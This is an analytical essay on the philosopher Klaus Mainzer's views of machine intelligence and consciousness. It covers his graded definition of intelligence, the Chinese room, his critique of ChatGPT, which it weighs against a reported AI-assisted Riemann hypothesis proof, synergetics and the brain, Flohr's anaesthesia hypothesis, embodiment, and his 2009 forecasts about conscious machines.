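# Klaus Mainzer on machine consciousness and whether AI can have a mind

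## Mainzer's work and his distinction between intelligence and consciousness

Klaus Mainzer (born 1947) is a German philosopher of science who works on complex systems, the foundations of computing and artificial intelligence. He studied mathematics, physics and philosophy in Münster and took his doctorate there in 1973. After a professorship in Konstanz, he taught philosophy of science in Augsburg from 1988 to 2008, then held a chair in the same field at the Technical University of Munich until 2016. The European Academy of Sciences and Arts, a learned society in Salzburg, re-elected him president in March 2025 (*ELECTION of a new Presidium*, 2025). He was still president in 2026, when the Moldovan Academy of Sciences made him an honorary member (*EASA President Klaus Mainzer elected as Honorary Member*). His books on brains and machines begin with *Thinking in Complexity* (1994), which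 treats matter, life, mind and society as systems of many interacting parts. His most widely read book on AI is *Künstliche Intelligenz – Wann übernehmen die Maschinen?* ("Artificial Intelligence: When Do Machines Take Over?", 2016, enlarged edition 2019). In *Artificial Intelligence of Neuromorphic Systems* (2024), he examined hardware modelled on nerve tissue and whether it could lead to artificial general intelligence.

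Mainzer regards consciousness as an ordered state that arises when very many neurons interact. In a 2009 interview, he said that conscious machines with feelings were conceivable in later centuries. He thinks present computers already outperform people at some tasks and don't need consciousness to do so.

Everyday speech does not clearly separate consciousness, self-consciousness, understanding and intelligence. A system is conscious if it has experiences, so that there is something it is like to be that system. Self-consciousness is awareness of oneself as the one having experiences, and a newborn child may well be conscious without it. Understanding is a grasp of why something holds, and it shows in use. For example, a pupil who understands what a prime number is can work out that 91 is not prime, because it equals 7 times 13. Intelligence in the functional sense is the ability to solve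 problems, and an observer judges it by what a system does, regardless of whether the system experiences anything.

### A definition of intelligence by degrees

Researchers traditionally defined artificial intelligence as the simulation of intelligent human thought and action. Mainzer (2019), in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, objects that nobody has defined "intelligent human thought", and that this definition makes humans the measure of intelligence even though evolution has produced many organisms with different degrees of it. Engineers have also long since built systems that run traffic or power grids on their own, often in ways quite unlike a person's. Following Einstein, who said that time is what a clock measures, Mainzer argues that a definition of intelligence should rest on measurable quantities.

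Mainzer's working definition is that a system is intelligent if it can solve problems independently and efficiently. Its degree of intelligence depends on how independent the system is, how complex the problem is and how efficient the procedure is. There is therefore no such thing as "the" intelligence, only degrees of it. Computer scientists can measure complexity and efficiency, and engineers have defined exact grades of independence for self-driving cars. Mainzer used the same wording in the first edition of *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2016), where he refers back to his 2003 textbook, so the idea is older than the present wave of machine learning.

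A thermostat works independently and wastes little effort, but it only has to compare two temperatures, which puts it near the bottom of the scale. A chess program also runs without help once someone has started it, and its problem is enormously harder. Its efficiency depends on whether one counts time or positions examined, since it can choose a move in a fraction of a second but may examine millions of positions to do so, far more than any grandmaster. A chatbot that answers one question at a time depends on its user for every next step, while the same model may work alone for hours on a long programming task. It handles problems from spelling to advanced mathematics and uses a great deal of computing power for all of them.

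Applying the definition in this way exposes some gaps. It contains three quantities but no rule for combining them, so it can't rank two systems when each is ahead on a different quantity. It may not settle, for example, whether the chess program or the chatbot is more intelligent. It also leaves out breadth, so a chess program that can do nothing else might rank above a wolf. Yet Mainzer himself faults the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, programs that drew conclusions from a stock of specialist rules, for having no general knowledge of the world. These gaps matter little to engineers who want to compare two self-driving cars.

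The definition does not mention experience. An engineer can establish all three degrees by watching what the system does, timing it and counting its steps. Two systems could therefore match in every degree even if only one of them had experiences. Mainzer accepts this separation of intelligence from experience, though only in passing. He writes that machines have overtaken people in single abilities such as processing speed and storage, and that "consciousness" of the human kind was by no means necessary for that.

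The remark concerns only particular abilities, so there might still be other problems that only a conscious system could solve. Even if consciousness is not necessary for a task, a machine that does the task could still be conscious. Mainzer discusses consciousness itself much later in the book, together with the emotions, in the chapter on neural networks and brains.

### The Turing test and the Chinese room

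The older way of judging machine intelligence by performance is the test that the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. As Mainzer describes it, an observer exchanges typed messages with a partner who may be a person or a computer, and the machine counts as intelligent if the observer cannot tell which it is. In Turing's sample dialogue, the partner declines to write a poem about the Forth Bridge, takes about thirty seconds to add 34,957 to 70,764, and finds a checkmate with the rook. No computer needs half a minute for such a sum, but an immediate answer would reveal that the partner was a machine. The test therefore measures how closely a machine resembles a human partner, including how slowly it answers.

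Mainzer's definition does not use this human yardstick. A factory's control system can solve hard problems on its own but would fail Turing's test. Still, both approaches are based only on performance, which the American philosopher John Searle attacked in 1980 with his Chinese room thought experiment.

Searle imagines himself shut in a room. People outside pass him cards with questions in Chinese, a language he does not know. He uses a rule book to choose which signs to hand back, going only by the shapes of the signs he receives. If the rules are good enough, the people outside get sensible answers and think he speaks Chinese, yet he does not understand a word. A computer running a program also handles signs by formal rules, so it could pass Turing's test without understanding anything. The best-known reply is that the man is only a part, and that the whole system of man, rules and cards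 does understand Chinese. Searle answered that he could learn all the rules by heart, so that the whole system was inside him, and still not understand Chinese.

In the 2005 paper *The Embodied Mind*, Mainzer briefly discusses the Chinese room and calls it "an exaggeration, because even for using formal rules we need procedural knowledge". Procedural knowledge is knowing how to do something, such as driving a car, as opposed to knowledge that can be written down in sentences. If applying a rule always required another rule, nobody could ever begin, so at some point a person must simply be able to apply one. Mainzer adds that people learn a foreign language mainly by talking, and he concludes that formal rules can represent linguistic competence only within limits.

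Mainzer's comment is a weak answer to Searle. Searle can grant that the man in the room has know-how, since the man knows how to find a page and copy a sign, but this know-how is about shapes and gives him no knowledge of Chinese. The comment is a stronger objection to the assumption that someone could write a complete rule book for Chinese conversation.

The comment fits present-day chatbots less well. They learn language from examples rather than from a book of grammar rules, and what they learn is spread over a huge number of numerical weights. In the 2005 paper, Mainzer described the same thing on a small scale in NETtalk, a neural network that learnt to pronounce written text without being given rules of pronunciation. Its skill, too, lay in its weights. By that standard, a chatbot has the implicit knowledge that rule-based programs lacked, even if it has no body with which to acquire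 it as people do, so a lack of such knowledge can't be the reason for denying that it understands.

### ChatGPT as a stochastic machine

In *Grenzen der KI* ("Limits of AI"), Mainzer (2025) contrasts symbolic AI, which derives conclusions from rules by logic, with the statistical learning on which neural networks rely. Statistical learning starts from a finite series of observations (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), each a pair of an input and an output. The pairs are assumed to come independently from the same random process, with some probability distribution P(X, Y). An algorithm then infers features of this distribution, such as how likely an output is for a given input. The regularities it finds depend only on that distribution.

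A chatbot is trained on news, books, social media, online forums, images and recorded speech. The program reproduces patterns it has recognized in this data, and developers improve its output step by step with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever scores better. Mainzer therefore concludes that ChatGPT is only a "stochastic machine", one that works with probabilities and recombines what it has taken in.

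Mainzer still grants that ChatGPT passes the Turing test in many fields, and its results simulate a large part of the background knowledge and intuition that the expert systems lacked. He also argues that if a machine can take over so much of journalism and the humanities, a good deal of the work people did there must have been recombination too.

Mainzer finds that ChatGPT lacks logical and causal reasoning. He writes that it cannot do even the simplest mathematics. It might reproduce the definition of a prime number if that text is in its store, but it cannot draw conclusions from the definition or decide whether a given number is prime. He also says that it cannot write computer programs. In his view, it imitates and recombines stored fragments by guessing, though at an astonishing level.

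The complaint about causes goes back to an eighteenth-century dispute. David Hume held that people who often see thunder follow lightning come to expect it, and that causation is no more than this habit. Immanuel Kant held that reason brings the concept of cause to experience, forms hypotheses about causal laws and tests them by experiment. Mainzer associates statistical learning with Hume's view and natural science with Kant's.

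A barometer's needle falls before a storm, so anyone who has watched both can predict the storm from the needle, but pushing the needle down by hand does not cause a storm. In the notation of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist whose work Mainzer cites, P(storm | low reading) is high, while P(storm | do(low reading)), the probability once somebody has forced the reading down, is the ordinary probability of a storm. Observations of the needle and the weather determine only the first probability, because different causal arrangements can produce the same distribution. Determining the second requires an experiment or assumptions about the laws at work, and more data of the same kind do not help. This is why Mainzer calls statistical learning without causal knowledge of the field "blind", however large the data, and why he wants engineers to combine machine learning with causal learning and with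 proof assistants, programs that check every step of a logical argument.

### A proof about prime numbers

Events have overtaken what Mainzer wrote about mathematics and programming, including his own example, the Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of this 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the primes. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes his statement: "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis." Claude is Anthropic's language model.

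The hypothesis concerns the number of primes up to x, written π(x). For instance, there are 25 primes up to 100, so π(100) = 25. The logarithmic integral Li(x), a smooth function, approximates this count, and the hypothesis is equivalent to a tight limit on the error: |π(x) − Li(x)| ≤ C · √x · log x for some constant C and all x ≥ 2.

Alpöge published the 17-million-line proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a mathematical argument line by line. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians ran the proof through several proof-checkers and announced the next day that every step was valid. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge chose the direction, starting in an easier setting and then moving to another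 in which two ideas might combine. He says Claude made a crucial suggestion towards the end.

After this, nobody can maintain that such systems are incapable of the simplest mathematics. The claim about programs no longer holds either, given that Williams thinks the proof is likely longer than all the Lean code humans have written. Mainzer's description does roughly fit ChatGPT as it was after its launch in November 2022, and he cites a text from that year for his verdict that it guesses and associates. But the description was out of date by the time his chapter appeared in 2025.

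Mainzer's remedy has held up much better than his description. He called for combining machine learning with proof assistants, and Lean is a proof assistant. Claude could not have reached the result by guessing blindly and having Lean reject the bad guesses. Almost every possible next step in a long proof is useless, and a checker that rejects an error does not supply the idea needed to fix it. A model that completes such a proof must propose steps in a way that tracks what follows from what. This counts against the defence, which a supporter of the chapter could offer, that Claude only guesses and Lean supplies all the logic. If Claude's method is still called recombination of patterns, then recombination can amount to logical reasoning, and the word "stochastic" no longer describes a limit.

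It is harder to say whether Claude understands the proof. If we judge by use, as with the pupil and the number 91, it has a kind of understanding, since it helped to draw consequences that nobody had drawn before. Mathematicians usually also want an explanation of why the theorem is true that a person can follow, and so far there is none. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Perhaps the model has no overview of its own argument, or perhaps no short version exists.

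None of this bears on causal reasoning, since numbers do not cause anything. Mainzer's argument about causal reasoning has a different weakness, in that it assumes the learner only receives passive observations. Books and articles report many experiments, and a model that runs a program, reads the error message, changes one line and runs it again is intervening and observing the effect. How far this extends to medicine or physics has to be tested, and "blind" seems too strong a word to use before then.

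Claude helped to solve an extremely complex problem, with partial independence and, at 17 million lines, doubtful efficiency. On Mainzer's definition, this shows only a degree of intelligence and does not establish that Claude is conscious. Nor does being a stochastic machine rule out consciousness. Mainzer wrote in 2005 that the human brain has "stochastic dynamics", and human beings are conscious. If ChatGPT is not conscious, then on his view the reason must lie in how its parts interact and in the states they form together, which nobody can determine from its answers.

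## Consciousness as a self-organized state of the brain

In chapter 4 of *Thinking in Complexity*, Mainzer explains how the parts of a brain form common states. He treats the brain as a complex system, in which order arises from many local interactions without a central controller. A neuron receives signals from other neurons and fires when their combined effect passes a threshold. In 2005 Mainzer estimated that the brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections between them. Perception and thought appear only in patterns of many neurons, not in any single one, which makes them emergent properties of the brain. In *The emergence of mind and brain* (2008), he gives an evolutionary reason for this design: genes can't prepare an organism for every situation, so its brain has to organize itself as it learns.

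The connections change with use. The Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that a connection grows stronger when the cells it links are active together. In the simplest formula, its strength w changes by Δw = η · x · y, where x and y are 1 for a firing cell and 0 for a silent one, and η is a small learning rate. A child who often sees a lemon while tasting it strengthens the connections between the neurons for yellow, for the shape and for sourness. Later the sight of a lemon alone may activate the neurons for sourness. A group of neurons that fire together in this way and so represent something is called a cell assembly.

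### Order parameters

Because nobody can follow all these neurons one by one, Mainzer describes them as a whole, using a method from synergetics, which the German physicist Hermann Haken developed from his work on lasers. Haken (2017), in *What Can Synergetics Contribute to Embodied Aesthetics?*, calls it a comprehensive mathematical theory of how structures form by self-organization in complex systems. At low power, the atoms in a laser emit light independently, as in a lamp. Above a certain power, one light wave outgrows the others and makes the atoms emit in step with it. The strength of this wave is an order parameter, one of the few slowly changing quantities that describe the overall pattern. Haken says the wave "enslaves" the atoms, and he calls the relationship circular causality because the atoms' light also sustains the wave.

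A textbook example, which is not Mainzer's own, shows the mathematics. Let x be the order parameter and a an outside influence, such as how far the laser's power lies above the threshold:

dx/dt = ax − x³

With a = −1, x shrinks to 0 from any starting value, and no pattern forms. With a = 0.25, the right-hand side is zero at x = 0, x = 0.5 and x = −0.5, but 0 is now unstable. The slightest disturbance from 0 grows until x settles at 0.5 or −0.5, and which one it reaches depends on chance. A state in which a system settles is called an attractor, and the change from one attractor to two as a rises past 0 is a simple example of a phase transition.

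We can add a fast variable s, standing for one of the many parts, with ds/dt = −100s + x². If time is in seconds, s on its own would almost vanish within a twentieth of a second, while x takes several seconds to settle. So s stays close to x²/100, which is 0.0025 once x has reached +0.5 or −0.5. Anyone who knows x also knows s, and would know a million other such variables too. So far, the influence runs only from x to s. Replacing −x³ in the first equation with −100xs makes the causality circular. Since s is about x²/100, the new term is still about −x³, but now the parts that x governs also limit its growth.

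Mainzer applies the method to the brain. Vergauwen (2010), in *Will Science and Consciousness Ever Meat?*, quotes the 2007 edition of *Thinking in Complexity*, where Mainzer explains the emergence of mental states by "the evolution of (macroscopic) order parameters of cerebral assemblies" and interprets assemblies with mental states as attractors. One example is the drawing that people see either as a vase or as two faces. Mainzer wrote in 2005 that what a person sees depends on which detail they happen to notice first, much as a small disturbance sends x to one side or the other. He added that a chip with an artificial neural network reproduces this switching, and that a few pixels decide the outcome. Few people would conclude that the chip experiences seeing a face.

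The method has worked well for some kinds of behaviour. In experiments by the American neuroscientist Scott Kelso, which Haken helped to model in the 1980s, people moved both index fingers from side to side in parallel. When they sped up, the fingers suddenly switched to mirror-image movement. The order parameter was the difference in timing between the two fingers. Nobody has yet found an order parameter for consciousness.

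Mainzer's wording varies on whether a mental state is such a pattern or only accompanies one. Mainzer (2002), in *Time and consciousness*, understands consciousness "as a macroscopic, global-ordered state of neural switching patterns", which seems to equate the two. In 2005 he wrote that perceptions, emotions, thoughts and consciousness "correspond" to neural patterns, and elsewhere that the brain's attractors are "correlated" with them. He is most explicit in the 2007 edition, where he holds that consciousness is neither independent of brain activity "nor simply identical" with it, nor an epiphenomenon (a by-product without effects of its own). So he matches mental states with brain states without identifying them, which leaves open what connects the two.

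### The binding problem and the sense of time

An assembly also has to hold together the features of a single object. Singer (2009), in *The Brain, a Complex Self-organizing System*, gives the example of someone who sees a barking dog, touches its fur and judges it friendly. Different areas of the brain process the look, the sound, the touch and the emotional tone, and no centre combines them. The binding problem is how the brain nevertheless perceives one dog and does not attach the bark to a cat standing beside it.

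One solution would be a special neuron for every combination of features. With ten colours, ten shapes, ten sounds and ten textures, 40 neurons are enough for the features, but the combinations would need 10,000 more. Mainzer writes that observations of the brain have refuted this theory of "grandmother cells". But Singer, a neurophysiologist whose findings Mainzer relies on, says the brain does use such neurons for frequent, fixed combinations, although they are too rigid for new ones. For new combinations, it uses assemblies, in which the same neurons combine in new ways, like the letters of the alphabet.

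Several assemblies are usually active at once, so the rest of the brain needs a way to tell which neurons belong together. Singer hypothesizes that a neuron signals the presence of its feature by how often it fires, and its membership of an assembly by when it fires. Suppose the neurons for the bark and the fur fire at 0, 25 and 50 milliseconds, and those for a cat's meow at 10, 35 and 60. They all fire equally often, but the bark and fur neurons fire at the same times as each other, which marks them as part of the same assembly.

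Singer also sees evidence that signals must be synchronized across large parts of the brain to become conscious. But synchrony can't be enough, because in a generalized epileptic seizure huge numbers of neurons fire in step while the patient is unconscious. The ordered state Mainzer has in mind must therefore be of a particular kind.

A large experiment published in 2025 showed how hard it is to say which kind. The Cogitate Consortium had supporters of two leading theories fix their predictions in advance, then recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at faces, objects and letters. It did not find the lasting synchrony at the back of the cortex that integrated information theory predicts. It also generally did not find the renewed burst of frontal activity that global neuronal workspace theory predicts when an image disappears.

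Mainzer also applies his approach to the experience of time. Processes in the brain run at different rhythms, and he connects time consciousness with changes in the brain's states of consciousness. He argues that time consciousness does not contradict physics and that complex interactions between neurons can explain it. Singer adds that the brain's patterns probably never repeat exactly, since otherwise we would have no notion of time.

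Mainzer also asks how a computer's machine time relates to human time consciousness. A processor's clock puts its steps in order, but order alone is not an experience of time. The American psychologist William James pointed out in 1890 that a succession of feelings is not a feeling of succession. Someone who hears a melody hears each note as following the one before, so the earlier note must still be present in some way. James's point applies to brains as much as to computers, and a full explanation would have to show how a brain represents the order of its own states.

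### Flohr's hypothesis about anaesthesia

Mainzer comes closest to a specific mechanism of consciousness when he discusses "meta-cell-assemblies", assemblies that represent the brain's own states. Marciszewski (2007) quotes the passage in *Computational Dynamics of Complex Systems*. A person who has the impression of a green tree may also be conscious of looking at it, which requires an assembly that represents an internal state. The reticular formation, a network in the brain stem that regulates wakefulness, activates the cortex and makes assemblies more likely to form. The speed at which they form determines the number, complexity and duration of representations. Mainzer reports as speculation the idea that consciousness and self-consciousness depend on how fast meta-cell-assemblies form, citing a 1991 paper by the German brain researcher Hans Flohr.

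In this passage Mainzer calls consciousness "a self-referential state of self-reflexion", which describes self-consciousness. The impression of the green tree is already an experience, whether or not one is aware of oneself as seeing it. The speculation could therefore be right about self-consciousness and still leave plain experience unexplained. Marciszewski notes that a further assembly could represent the state of the meta-assembly, another could represent that one, and so on. He expects feedback between these levels to produce surprising new abilities, but it is unclear at which level experience would begin.

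Flohr's mechanism centres on the NMDA receptor, a channel in the membrane of a neuron. It opens fully only if the transmitter glutamate arrives while the receiving cell is already active, so it detects the coincidence that Hebb's rule requires. Calcium then flows in and can strengthen the connection. In *The NMDA receptor and general anaesthetic action*, Flohr argues that conscious states depend on higher-order representations, that large assemblies realize these representations, and that the receptor enables such assemblies to form. In *An information-processing theory of anesthesia* (1995), he adds that the receptor's activity determines how fast they form, and that people lose consciousness if and only if the brain's representational activity falls below a critical threshold. He goes further than Mainzer by identifying the occurrence of such representations with the appearance of conscious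 phenomena.

Flohr's evidence comes from anaesthetics. He says that every drug that directly blocks the NMDA receptor, or the changes that calcium sets off, has anaesthetic properties, and ketamine is a well-known example. He thinks drugs that mainly act elsewhere disturb the receptor indirectly, and in *Sensations and brain processes* he extends the explanation to brain stem injuries. This makes the hypothesis hard to test, because if any cause of unconsciousness can count as an indirect effect on the receptor, hardly any drug that puts people to sleep could count against it.

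A drug that blocks the receptor and leaves people conscious would count against the hypothesis. Ketamine comes close, because people under it can be unresponsive and still have vivid experiences. Later researchers have also moved away from the idea of a single pathway. In *General Anesthesia and Apical Function*, Phillips and colleagues adopt a 2017 classification by Mashour and Hudetz that divides general anaesthetics into three classes. Dexmedetomidine, for example, lowers the level of consciousness through arousal systems below the cortex, whereas ketamine reduces or distorts the contents of consciousness.

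Flohr could reply that ketamine blocks the receptor only partly, so the brain stays above his threshold. The drug also has other targets, which makes any conclusion from it less certain. Still, the findings better fit the narrower hypothesis that the receptor matters for binding, and perhaps for the sense of oneself, but is not necessary for experience. Low doses of ketamine make it harder for healthy people to combine the elements of a texture into a figure, and people who take it often feel detached.

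### The argument from emergence

Mainzer's general account does not depend on Flohr's receptor or any other detail of animal brains. It supports an argument that systems made of other materials could also have mental states. According to this argument, mental states are ordered states of the brain, and such states arise by general laws of complex systems that are not tied to one material.

Mainzer states both premises about laws and draws the conclusion himself. Vergauwen reports that Mainzer expects it to be possible in principle to create artificial minds "with their own kinds of cognitive states", because the mathematical principles do not depend on how the human brain is built. But Mainzer holds only a weaker form of the premise about mental states, that they correspond to ordered brain states. This correspondence might hold only in living brains, so the conclusion also requires the assumption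 that the right kind of order is enough for a mental state in any material. Getting from cognitive states to conscious machines requires the further assumption that such order is enough for experience.

The generality of the laws does not justify these additions. Near the threshold, the same equation for x can describe a laser and a layer of fluid that starts to circulate when heated from below. Systems with the same equation share the features of the pattern, such as the threshold and the two stable states, but they can differ in everything else, including whether they are wet or emit light. The argument works only if experience is a feature of the pattern, like the threshold, rather than of the material, like wetness.

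In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the British neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms and that computation may not be a sufficient basis for it. He considers real artificial consciousness unlikely on the current path, but more plausible if AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. Mainzer could accept much of this, because a living cell is also a self-organizing system that needs a constant supply of energy, and he describes the brain's order as "far from thermal equilibrium" too. They would then disagree mainly about how much of a living body's organization a machine has to reproduce to be conscious.

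### The hard problem

The philosopher David Chalmers disputed the assumption that order is enough for experience. In 1995 he separated questions about what a brain does, such as how it tells colours apart, from the question of why any of this comes with experience, which he called the hard problem. He thought nonlinear dynamics might give a new account of what the brain does, but objected that "from dynamics, one only gets more dynamics".

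Water illustrates his point. Being liquid is just a way of behaving, so we have fully explained it once we know how water's molecules slide past one another. A complete theory of the order parameters in a brain in pain would explain how the pattern forms, what sustains it and how it makes the person pull a hand away from the stove, but we could still ask why it hurts.

Such a theory could still explain a good deal about experience. The American biologist Gerald Edelman regarded qualia, the felt qualities of experience, as distinctions that the brain draws among many signals. Similarities between brain patterns might then explain why orange looks more like red than like blue. But this explains only how experiences differ from one another, not why experience exists at all, which is Chalmers's question.

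Vergauwen defends the dynamical approach with an emergentist reply. When a system reaches a certain level of organization, it gains new properties that have effects of their own. These properties determine which powers of the parts come into play, as the laser's wave determines when the atoms emit light, but they do not alter the laws of physics. Vergauwen also draws on the American anthropologist Terrence Deacon, who places mental experience among the processes that involve information and memory, so that past patterns affect the system's whole future. Deacon thinks non-organic systems might achieve this, but not through the fixed operations of a computing machine.

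This reply is better suited to an objection by the philosopher Jaegwon Kim. He argued that if every physical event already has a sufficient physical cause, a mental state distinct from all physical states has nothing left to cause. The emergentist can point out that patterns have effects, but the strength of a light wave is itself a physical quantity, so the example gives a causal role only to the pattern, not to a feeling distinct from it.

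If the feeling were identical with the pattern, as Flohr holds, it would have the same effects as the pattern. The identity would also resolve Chalmers's question of why the feeling accompanies the pattern, since it makes no sense to ask why a thing accompanies itself. Ancient astronomers might have wondered why the morning star and the evening star never appear together, but the question no longer arose once people knew that both are Venus. Mainzer cannot give this answer while denying that consciousness is simply identical with brain activity.

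In the 2007 edition, Mainzer calls the problem of qualia "solvable". He argues that qualia emerge when self-conscious organisms interact bodily with their environment, and that nonlinear dynamics can explain this. He adds that "the actual feeling is an individual experience". He rejects both the view that a physical description misses the essence of a felt state and the view that felt states reduce to brain states, calling them "ideological reductionisms".

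Vergauwen similarly concedes in his reply to Chalmers that the approach was never meant to explain what an individual experience is like. Edelman also thought it wrong to expect this of a theory, since a theory of a hurricane is not a hurricane, and a theory of wine tasting does not give its reader the taste of wine. That is true, but Chalmers asks why the brain process comes with an experience at all, not for a theory that produces experiences in its readers. Mainzer's answer does not address that question.

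The gap matters more for machines than for people. Each of us knows from our own case that a human brain can have experiences, and we can reasonably assume the same of other people because their brains are so similar to ours. A machine might resemble us only in the equations that describe its patterns, and Mainzer's account gives no way to tell whether such a machine would have experiences.

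## Bodies, feelings and the possibility of conscious machines

Mainzer does not think that a brain could have a mind without a body. In *The Embodied Mind*, the 2005 paper in which he commented on the Chinese room, he argues against computational functionalism, which treats the mind as software and the brain as hardware. On that view, a computer running the right program would have a mind too. He objects with the thesis of embodiment, which holds that most of what people know is practical and unconscious, that a body learns it by acting in a particular setting, and that nobody could write it down.

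In one of Mainzer's examples, a robot stands in front of a table with a ball and a cup on it. A classical robot stores statements such as BEHIND(CUP, BALL), which it has to keep updating because they become false as it moves around the table. A person simply looks again or points. Likewise, a boy on a bicycle swerves to avoid a snail without drawing any inference. Mainzer adds that a professor of logic may fail in many practical situations.

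### A robot that learns by bumping into things

Mainzer's positive example is a simple robot with wheels, proximity sensors and collision sensors. Its neural network has a layer of neurons for each kind of sensor and another for movements. In a typical design, the robot at first turns aside only when its collision neurons fire. When it hits a chair leg, its proximity neurons are active too, so Hebb's rule strengthens the connection between the two groups. Suppose each collision adds 0.2 to the connection, and a collision neuron fires once its input exceeds 0.5. After three collisions the connection is 0.6, so the proximity signal alone is enough to make the robot turn before it touches the chair. The robot learns to do this without a map of the room or a rule about furniture, and Mainzer calls this "pre-rational intelligence".

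He thinks higher abilities develop in a similar way, since infants form concepts by touching, grasping and tasting things. But the skilful movement in his examples is no evidence of consciousness, because bodies can do so much without it. He himself stresses that embodied knowledge is largely unconscious, and that people walk mostly without conscious control. A robot at the University of Illinois walks down a shallow slope with no central controller, driven by gravity, inertia and its contact with the ground.

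### The brain in a vat

Mainzer connects the body with self-consciousness when he discusses a thought experiment that the American philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1981. In it, a brain floats in a vat of nutrients, and a computer sends its nerve endings all the signals that a body would. Putnam argued that a word can refer to a thing only if the speaker has some causal contact with things of that kind. A brain that has always been in the vat has never had contact with a real vat, so its word "vat" refers at most to something in the computer's simulation.

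Mainzer infers that the brain alone cannot decide whether it is in a vat. He also claims that even self-awareness needs a body and bodily interactions. He reverses Descartes's "cogito, ergo sum" ("I think, therefore I am") to "sum, ergo cogito" ("I am, therefore I think").

The reversal does not follow from Putnam's argument, which is about what words refer to. The brain in the story has experiences, or there would be nobody to deceive. It can also think of itself as "I", even if it is wrong about vats. Dreaming is a similar case from real life. Dreamers' muscles are almost paralysed and they take in little through their senses, yet they see things and are afraid of them. Mainzer could reply that dreamers first learned to see and to fear with a waking body. That may be true, but it concerns how a mind develops, and a developed mind might still be able to continue without a body.

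### Simulated and real feelings

The 2005 paper also discusses software that imitates emotions. Programmers give an agent a few basic emotions, such as fear, anger and joy, each with an intensity that events and other emotions can raise or lower. In a simplified version, an agent's fear might equal half its previous fear, plus the present threat, minus 0.4 times its joy. If its previous fear is 0.2, the threat is 0.6 and its joy is 0.5, its new fear is 0.1 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.5, so an agent programmed to run away when its fear exceeds 0.4 would run away. Mainzer sees a practical use for this, because people who lack information often trust their emotions more readily than a slow analysis. He also mentions Mark II, a Japanese robot that recognizes the expression on a human face and responds with a suitable one.

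Mainzer regards such models as "only behavioral". The number 0.5 makes the agent run, and the calculation works whether or not the agent feels anything. But he adds that the models could in principle be "embodied into neurochemical brains and bodies in order to produce feelings".

Mainzer does not explain what the chemistry would add. Fear in an animal involves adrenaline, a racing heart and a changed state of the whole brain. Perhaps nothing can be afraid without such chemistry, in which case a robot made of metal and silicon will never have feelings, however good its software is. Or perhaps chemistry is the only means we know of, and other materials with the same organization could produce feelings too. Mainzer's general view favours the second possibility, since he does not tie the laws of self-organization to any one material. He also wrote in *The emergence of self-conscious systems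 from symbolic AI to embodied robotics* (2006) that evolution's laws could allow "completely different forms of life on different material basis".

### The 2009 interview

In *Können Roboter lieben?* ("Can Robots Love?"), Haupt (2009) interviewed Mainzer and the engineer Martin Buss, who led a Munich research cluster on machines with cognitive abilities. She began with a British comedy sketch in which a talking weighing machine declares its love to a passer-by, and asked whether robots could have feelings. Buss preferred to ask whether a robot should be allowed to love, and who decides.

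Speaking at the time of the 200th anniversary of Darwin's birth, Mainzer said he thought people were now continuing evolution through technology. A robot as a life partner might shock his own generation, he said, but he could imagine that in later centuries machines might have consciousness, and therefore feelings too. Robots' sensors were already quite advanced, and he called them the first steps towards sensation. He added that evolution had begun with the simplest microbes and produced our form of life relatively quickly, whereas robotics research was only about twenty years old.

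Buss disliked the comparison with evolution because it reminded him of *Terminator* and *The Matrix*. He wanted robots to improve people's lives, and they still had a long way to go. Researchers had tried and failed for decades to write a program for loading and unloading a dishwasher. Two of his colleagues had built a robot that took five hours to find its way from the university to Marienplatz, in the centre of Munich, by asking passers-by.

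Buss and Mainzer agreed about embodiment. Buss held that intelligence can develop only through touching, perceiving and acting. This is no longer tenable as a claim about all intelligence, because Claude has no body and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Mainzer said that every kind of thinking depends heavily on the senses, and that even mathematics has an emotional basis in us. That may still be true of human beings.

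Mainzer then estimated the computing capacity of the brain:

10¹¹ neurons × 10³ synapses per neuron = 10¹⁴ synapses

10¹⁴ synapses × 200 operations per second = 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second

Mainzer said that an ordinary laptop might overtake the brain in the 2020s, because the capacity of computers doubles every twelve months, or every eighteen according to others. A laptop in 2009 performed roughly 2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second, a million times fewer than the brain. Closing that gap takes about twenty doublings, which would last until 2029 at the faster rate and until 2039 at the slower one, so his date depends on the faster rate. The number of synapses affects the date less, because ten times as many would add only three or four doublings.

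Buss expected an ordinary computer to overtake one brain by 2051 and all living people combined by 2057. That would require about 33 doublings in six years, or roughly one every two months.

Mainzer added that computing power is not everything, because the brain's activity also makes our feelings and imagination possible, and realizing these in a computer would take another great leap. Hardware has since reached his figure, but that gives no reason to think it feels anything. In 2024 the chip maker Nvidia advertised up to 2 × 10¹⁶ operations per second for a single Blackwell chip, though only with very low-precision numbers.

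### Mainzer's statements after 2009

In later years Mainzer talked more about what machines should do than about what they might feel. In a talk on 30 May 2012, reported in the Zentrum für Literatur- und Kulturforschung Berlin's *Robotik und KI*, he said that humanoid robots should in the long run learn and develop on their own without being governed by emotion. He could hold this view and still believe that emotional machines are possible.

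In the 2016 edition of his AI book, Mainzer wrote that machines had overtaken people in individual abilities without needing consciousness. In *Neuronale Netze simulieren Gehirne*, a chapter of the 2019 edition, he names cognition, emotion and consciousness as what distinguishes brains from other information systems. He is describing a present difference and does not say that engineers can never remove it.

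In *Artificial intelligence and neurorobotics*, Hanel (2016) writes that the machine in front of us may one day be a "person", and cites Mainzer in support. But the view she attributes to him, that a neuromorphic computer might bring the leap to superintelligence, is about ability rather than personhood. In 2025 Mainzer denied that ChatGPT understands anything, but that applies to one kind of program, and conscious machines in later centuries might work quite differently.

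None of these statements contradicts his 2009 interview, which as of 2026 contains his only known forecast of when machines might be conscious.

### From sensor to sensation

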